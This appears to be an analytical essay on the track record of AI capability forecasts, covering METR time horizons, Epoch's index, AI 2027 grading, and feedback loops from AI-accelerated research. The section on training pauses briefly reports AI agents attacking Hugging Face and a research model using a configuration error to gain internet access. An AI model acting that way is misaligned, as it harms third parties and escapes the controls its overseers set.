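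The result depends heavily on which years the trend includes. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 60 minutes, these rates give about 200, 370 and 890 minutes for Opus 4.6. The last is 24% too high. METR calculated these rates after most of the growth had happened, so they are not forecasts, but they show that progress had sped up and that an auditor could make the trend look too slow or too fast by choosing the period afterwards.

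People who followed the field closely were also surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. Its author had raised his expectations after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

The LEAP panel made a similar error in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it to forecast the highest 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The highest until then was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.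 This already exceeded the public's year-end forecast, and the experts' forecast was only 10% higher, with seven months of the year left.

### Epoch's capabilities index

A single benchmark gives a short record, because it is too hard for all systems at first and too easy a few years later. Epoch AI combines dozens of them in its Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assumes that a system with capability *C* will on average score

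1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Many systems have taken several of the same tests, so Epoch can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together and put old and new systems on one scale.

Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A forecaster who extended the old rate from April 2024 would have expected a rise of about 19 points by September 2026. At the new rate the rise is about 36 points, so the forecast would be 17 points too low, or more than a year behind. Shale gas forecasts also missed a change in growth rate.

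The faster pace has been steady since then. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, predicted that the index would reach 169 by the end of the year. She was in effect extending the recent trend, and by September her prediction looked about right. On the same day she also forecast METR's 50% time horizon, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast already seemed clearly too low by early March.

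### AI 2027 and its pace

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, and the project has since graded them. Few writers of energy scenarios have graded their own work.

*AI 2027* is less clearly a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland himself expected an AI that could outdo the best human programmers to arrive in 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Scoring *AI 2027* as its authors' shared prediction would therefore attribute to Lifland a faster pace than he expected.

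The graders ask how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. For a single quantity, the idea is

pace = (time the scenario takes to reach a value)/(time reality takes to reach it).

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

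The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, averaged across categories of prediction. Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

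The overall figure is 65% when averaged by category, but the 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress. This is reasonable, but they chose the weights after seeing the results.

The score for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error. An outsider scoring the published claim would use the lower figure.

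The prediction about how much AI speeds up software research did worst, with a pace of 17%. The graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that they had mostly revised their estimate of the starting point. They now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so actual progress was well behind the scenario from the start.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its working figure. Progress may have sped up, but part of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from grading a different set of predictions. The graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

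Some predictions about politics and public opinion failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority, but the graders found no sign of this. The least accurate numerical prediction was for public attention to AI, which hardly changed in the poll the graders had chosen, though they suspect the poll was a poor measure.

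### Dates that move

Forecasts of a date are harder to score than forecasts of a percentage, because until the event happens an auditor can only rule out dates that have passed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public forecasts, some of which have already failed. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which the compiler marks as mostly false. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) in 2025, but none did.

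The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. To qualify, a single system has to pass several different tests, including learning to play an old Atari game from the screen and holding a conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person. In July 2026 the median of about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028.

Part of such a shift is automatic. If forecasters think an event is equally likely to happen every year, each year without it moves their median back by one year, even though they have learned nothing surprising. They have become more pessimistic about the pace of progress only if the median moves back faster than that. The wording of the question matters too, since a developer may have little reason to build one system that passes all the tests.

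The timelines behind *AI 2027* have been revised in both directions. They lengthened during 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August the project moved its dates slightly earlier again and specified that they assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company deliberately slows AI development, auditors will have to score those dates as conditional forecasts, as with the baselines in energy.

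### Why the errors point both ways

The forecasters who underestimated test scores were not the same people who overestimated other outcomes. The LEAP experts were a broad group who expected human-level AI fairly late, while the *AI 2027* team expected unusually rapid progress. If cautious forecasters predict test scores and those who expect rapid progress write scenarios, their errors will differ in sign even if both kinds of quantity are equally hard to predict.

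Looking at one group at a time avoids this problem. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey underestimated scores on Cybench but overestimated them on SWE-bench. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated SWE-bench scores and slightly underestimated revenue. So the direction of the error depends on what is being forecast, even among the same forecasters.

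In that survey, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's scores quite well and still be wrong about human-level AI, because most of the disagreement is about what high scores will lead to.

### Test sets, tools and ceilings

Some apparent forecasting errors come from flaws in the tests. The many faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted too high a score on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported on 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had test cases that reject correct solutions. A system that failed these problems, which make up 16% of the whole set, and solved all the others would score about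 84%, below the 88% that forecasters expected.

This doesn't fully excuse the forecast. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so some of the faulty ones could be solved. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. A model may pass a faulty test by recalling a memorized answer, so an 88% score might have reflected memorization.

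Publishers also change the questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a new version of FrontierMath after correcting errors in 42% of the problems, so forecasts made for the old version cannot be checked exactly against scores on the new one. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems to keep models from memorising them, so a score of 33% on one set may not be equivalent to 33% on the next.

A model's test score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes the test to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and at 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A forecast of 80%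 would have been too high by the first measure and too low by the second. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models, so forecasters should specify that one.

Whether a model may use tools raises the same problem. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts came due, other researchers reported 84.3% on MATH using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, well above the official 69.6%. A reader of Steinhardt's post found nothing in the Metaculus wording that ruled this out. A member of the team that created MATH replied that the question assumed no calculator, because a computer can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

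Benchmark saturation, when the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them, eventually makes it meaningless to score forecasts against that test. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, or all but one of the problems. The log odds at that score are 3.7, and solving the last problem would make them infinite. METR's time horizons have a similar limit. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours but considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks, so it may never be possible to check a forecast of 40 hours for the end of 2026.

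### Test scores and useful work

Even a perfect forecast of test scores would not show how much useful work AI systems can do. Epoch AI observes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy, give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Redwood Research similarly distinguishes software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check from other software tasks. Tasks that are easy to check are also the easiest to turn into test questions and to train models on, so benchmarks probably overstate progress on work that is hard to check.

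Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers slower. A later METR study found that they worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times on average. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast dates partly on figures like these. It starts Kokotajlo's calculation from a present speed-up of two times, and he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

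Revenue is another way to measure usefulness, since companies buy AI systems to do work. The AI Digest respondents underestimated it, with a log error of −0.64 after only a year. About half of that error came from an outdated starting value. The organisers gave them a combined revenue of $4.7 billion, but the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The other half came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

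## Which errors carry over to AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group of people to forecast both AI and climate technology. Three years later, their forecasts had proved too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether forecasting errors carry over between fields, and the direction of the error did not carry over. The mechanism behind an error may still do so if AI meets the conditions that produced the error elsewhere.

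### The same forecasters on two subjects

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these results:

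| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
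| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The percentages are the probabilities that forecasters gave to what happened, and the climate figures are median forecasts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

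Four AI questions are not much evidence. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of all four outcomes occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000. But the questions were not independent, because one better language model raises scores on several tests at once. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would have been 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the chance would have been 0.2% if the questions were independent and 8.6% if they were as closely linked as possible. The superforecasters therefore probably did underestimate AI, while the experts may partly have been unlucky.

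Individual forecasters didn't beat a no-change forecast or a trend forecast. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The result therefore shows little about AI, where a no-change forecast of test scores would have failed badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat the trend forecast.

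The tournament also can't show whom to believe about the distant future, because forecasters who did well on the three-year questions did not hold consistently different views on the risks of the coming century than those who did less well. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

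### Counting doublings instead of years

An error in a growth rate compounds, so its effect depends on how much growth the forecast covers. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double *n* times, and a share *s* of the expected growth (on a log scale) doesn't happen. Then

forecast/outcome = 2^(*sn*).

The table takes a doubling time of four months for METR's 50% time horizon and shows what happens if a third of the expected growth does not occur.

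| Forecast | Doublings expected | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American energy use, 28 years ahead | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% time horizon, one year ahead | 3 | 2 |
| 50% time horizon, five years ahead | 15 | 32 |

By this measure, a one-year forecast of AI capability is longer-range than Dupree and West's forecast of energy use in 2000. AI meets the condition for enormous compounding errors better than anything in the energy record, but those errors could go in either direction. OpenAI's compute trend gave a forecast that was far too high, and METR's trend from 2019 gave one that was far too low.

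Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to errors in the growth rate. If growth is a third slower than expected, a quantity takes 1.5 times as long as expected to reach any given level, however fast it was growing. A date five years away slips by two and a half years, which is a serious error but not a factor of 32. Someone who has to extrapolate a fast trend should therefore forecast when it will reach a given level, rather than its level in 2031. They then have to choose a level that matters, which is difficult.

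### Short records and a changing ruler

By Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend itself becomes the larger source of error once a forecast covers a longer period than its data. METR's series begins in 2019, but its faster growth dates only from about 2024, so a forecast that extends the recent rate to 2030 covers a much longer period than the data on that rate.

The data can also change after the fact, even for models that have already been tested. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of how long time horizons have taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR explains that the new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Time horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one, so the choice of tasks alone changes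 a one-year forecast by a factor of 1.5.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 may have come from models crossing this easy stretch. If so, extrapolating that growth would overestimate later progress. The easy stretch doesn't explain, however, why horizons kept growing fast after they passed an hour.

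The data also don't reveal a ceiling until growth slows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve, since small differences in the early points would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to describe past growth with an exponential, but it doesn't support predicting that growth will stay exponential.

### Slow capital beside fast software

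Hydrogen and direct air capture did worse than forecasters expected, partly because somebody has to finance, permit and build the plants. British modellers made the same mistake about carbon capture at power stations. AI also needs chip factories, data centres and power stations, and forecasts for these should tend to be too high for the same reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in three years.

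Software has no such delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Much of the drop came from changes that a developer can copy in weeks. A forecaster who assumes that methods stay fixed, or that they improve more slowly than they do, as Cotra did, will predict too little progress.

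Researchers disagree about how better algorithms and more computing combine. If one can replace the other, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as four times as many chips, and software can make up for a shortage of power. But many algorithmic improvements so far have helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms add nothing until someone has enough training compute to use them. In that case, if construction fell behind, forecasts of software progress would also be too high.

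AI developers are also linked by their funding, which depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A widely believed forecast of rapid progress therefore helps developers raise money for the chips that make it come true, much as the semiconductor roadmap helped chip makers coordinate. If investors stopped believing the forecast, several companies could cut spending on training at once.

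### Breaks that one method can cause

Growth is most likely to change suddenly when a few decision-makers or a single method drive it. Oil exporters could change American energy use, and a new drilling method could change gas production. The same is true of AI, because a handful of companies do most of the frontier training and quickly adopt one another's methods.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward its successes, is the recent example. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, says time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold after that. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation and can no longer grow faster than the total. Right or wrong, this prediction gives a cause and a date, unlike the bare claim that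 growth can't go on.

A trend can also break upwards. One team measured time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning, and used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast them. Its median forecast was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then estimated that OpenAI's model probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, so the forecast for the end of the decade may have come true in 2026. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the bottom of its full range, which runs from 8 minutes to an hour, would be more than a year ahead of the forecast.

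### One chart behind many forecasts

AI forecasters share many assumptions, so the spread of their forecasts is likely to understate the uncertainty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, including *AI 2027*, often rely on METR's measure and data. If METR's tasks are unlike real work, several forecasts that appear independent are wrong for the same reason.

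People close to the field can also be surprised together, as an assessment of the AI company Anthropic showed in November 2026. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Thezvi says he was not surprised.

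To correct for this, a reader can look for forecasters who start from different evidence, such as company revenue or planning records for power stations.

### Pauses in response to forecasts and incidents

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. The slowdown was thus partly a response to a forecast about an unreleased model.

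A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause was a response to this incident, not to a forecast. It lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

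OpenAI's August slowdown passes two of the three tests that the ozone warning passed, because the company acted and gave its reasons. The third test is whether the response was large enough to explain a gap between forecast and outcome, and it is less clear that the pauses pass it. If capability doubles every four months, and the 11-day September pause had stopped all AI progress everywhere, capability afterwards would have been about 6% lower than without the pause. That is too small a difference to explain why a forecast missed a date by a year.

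Holding back a finished model, by contrast, would lower the best public score without necessarily lowering the best score inside a company. A forecast that doesn't specify which score it means could be right about one and wrong about the other.

Put together, the conditions give the following expectations:

| Error | Condition that produces it | Does AI meet the condition? | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
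| Trend carried too far | Growth nears a limit of money, power or demand | Yes for training compute, unclear for capability | Too high |
| Trend bent too soon | Forecasters expect a slowdown without a dated cause | Often, especially on cautious panels | Too low |
| Slow driver omitted | The outcome needs plants, permits or machines | Yes for data centres and robots | Too high |
| Fast driver omitted | Methods improve while the model holds them fixed | Yes for software and test scores | Too low |
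| Discontinuity missed | A few firms or one method drive the trend | Yes | Either |
| Range too narrow | Forecasters share data and assumptions | Yes | Either, for many forecasters at once |
| Response to the forecast ignored | People with power act on it | Yes, though the pauses so far were short | Too high for warnings, too low where belief brings in money |

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

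A critic could accept every energy case but argue that none of them matters for AI. Power stations last for decades, while developers replace an AI model within months, so the two may belong to different reference classes (the groups of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate). The tournament supports this objection with respect to the direction of errors, so the fact that nuclear power forecasts were too high is no reason to lower a forecast of AI test scores.

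The objection is weaker against the mechanisms behind the errors, because errors in growth rates compound in any field and averaging any group's forecasts leaves their shared error in place. The comparison also works well for the parts of AI that most resemble energy, such as data centre power use, where the forecast is itself an energy forecast.

A second reason to doubt that these errors carry over is that AI forecasters can learn faster. Someone who forecast in 1972 how much energy would be used in 2000 had to wait 28 years to check, but someone who forecasts next year's test scores can correct her methods every year. Steinhardt did better in his second round than forecasters had done in the first. But frequent results don't guarantee correction. The IEA saw new solar statistics every year and kept forecasting that installations would stay flat. When the Forecasting Research Institute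 surveyed a panel in spring 2026, forecasters had been underestimating benchmark results for years, yet actual results nearly passed the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed.

Fast feedback is also available only for forecasts with short lead times. No AI forecaster has yet been able to learn from a series of ten-year forecasts, and the tournament's results showed that accuracy over three years is little help in judging beliefs about the rest of the century.

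The most serious objection is that AI can speed up AI research. Energy technologies have feedback loops too, since cheaper solar panels sell better and more production makes them cheaper still, but the panels don't help design better ones. If AI systems do more and more AI research, the growth rate could rise as capability rises, and any forecast that assumes a constant rate would be too low by a widening margin.

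### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists in all, set out what such a loop requires. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable. More capable systems add to the effort that goes into research, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is a product:

loop gain = (return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency).

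They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and use the natural logarithm of efficiency. If the gain is above one, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and chips stays constant, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below one, progress slows unless the number of researchers or chips keeps growing.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. They put the last term at 6.5, so a year's tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The gain therefore exceeds one if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

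The middle term is the hardest to measure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and even 9% is below 15%. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

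A gain below one can still make a large difference. On a log scale, 9% a point gives a gain of 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, and the sum 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … is 2.3. If the numbers of researchers and research chips kept growing as before, the loop would eventually more than double the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If engineers are really only twice as productive, the gain is 0.28 and the loop would multiply that growth by 1.4.

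Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR's best estimate was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. The doubling is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop with a gain of about 0.5 would be enough to produce it.

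The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave speed-ups of up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

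Tom Davidson, who has for several years modelled the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, now expects AI to automate that research sooner than he had thought (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He raised his estimate of the chance of runaway growth afterwards by less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. The doubling rules out only the view that this shortage would slow the loop immediately.

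The speed of progress alone doesn't show how strong the self-improvement loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes quickly shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a few weeks, growth can be faster than exponential for years without reaching infinity. A forecaster who fits a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date is therefore making a strong and mostly unstated assumption about how quickly the rounds will shorten.

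In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. Strengthening feedback from AI to research is a reason to expect trend forecasts of software progress to be too low. But it is still an omitted driver, so the remedy is the same as in energy forecasting. Forecasters should include the feedback in the model, state its strength and check that number every few months.

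### Correcting one date

A common kind of claim can show how these errors work in practice. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. When will a model reach 80 hours, or about two working weeks? Going from 16 to 80 is a factor of five, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.3, doublings. Counting from the middle of March gives:

| Assumption | Days needed | Date |
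|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days, the rate since 2024 | 207 | October 2026 |
| Doubling every four months | 283 | December 2026 |
| Doubling every 207 days, the rate in METR's 2025 paper | 481 | July 2027 |

The nine-month spread is too narrow because it reflects only the choice of trend. The starting value is also uncertain, since "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit. A true value of 24 hours would bring the four-month date forward to October 2026. The measurement error can be much larger than that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, while going from 16 hours to 80 takes only about 2.3.

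Past errors better show how wrong the growth rate could be. In the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons of three later models grew 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as the 207-day trend implied, typically 2.1 times. All three errors were in the same direction, but the EIA's record suggests that the size of past errors is a better guide than their direction, so the range should extend both ways. If the four-month trend is off by a similar factor, treating 2.1 as one standard deviation on a log scale gives an 80% range from July 2026 to March 2028. Three overlapping errors are a weak basis for a standard deviation, and the range still leaves out measurement error.

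The calculation so far assumes no break in the trend. In the four large misses in energy and computing, about a third of the expected growth took place. If the growth of time horizons slowed to a third of the four-month rate, models would reach 80 hours in July 2028. A 10% chance of such a break hardly changes the most likely date, but it raises the probability that no model has reached 80 hours from 13% to 18% for the end of 2027, and from 4% to 8% for the end of 2028. The 10% is a guess, because the growth rate has changed noticeably only about once in seven years of data.

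The corrected forecast is that an 80-hour horizon will most likely arrive around the end of 2026, with an 80% range of roughly July 2026 to spring 2028 and a small chance of a much longer wait. The evidence doesn't support a more exact forecast, such as a single month and year.

METR published a new assessment of public models in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also state in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This continued growth makes a break in the trend in the spring or summer of 2026 less likely, but it is compatible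 with all three doubling times.

Other evidence points to different dates depending on what the claim means. The assessment of Anthropic suggests an early date if unreleased models count, since the speed-up was clearest when METR included them. Naam's comparison suggests a later date if the claim is about real work. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of research task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend implied. METR's tests of judgment fit his account, since AI systems designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful. A model could therefore exceed 80 hours on METR's tasks well before anyone can give it two weeks of ordinary research.
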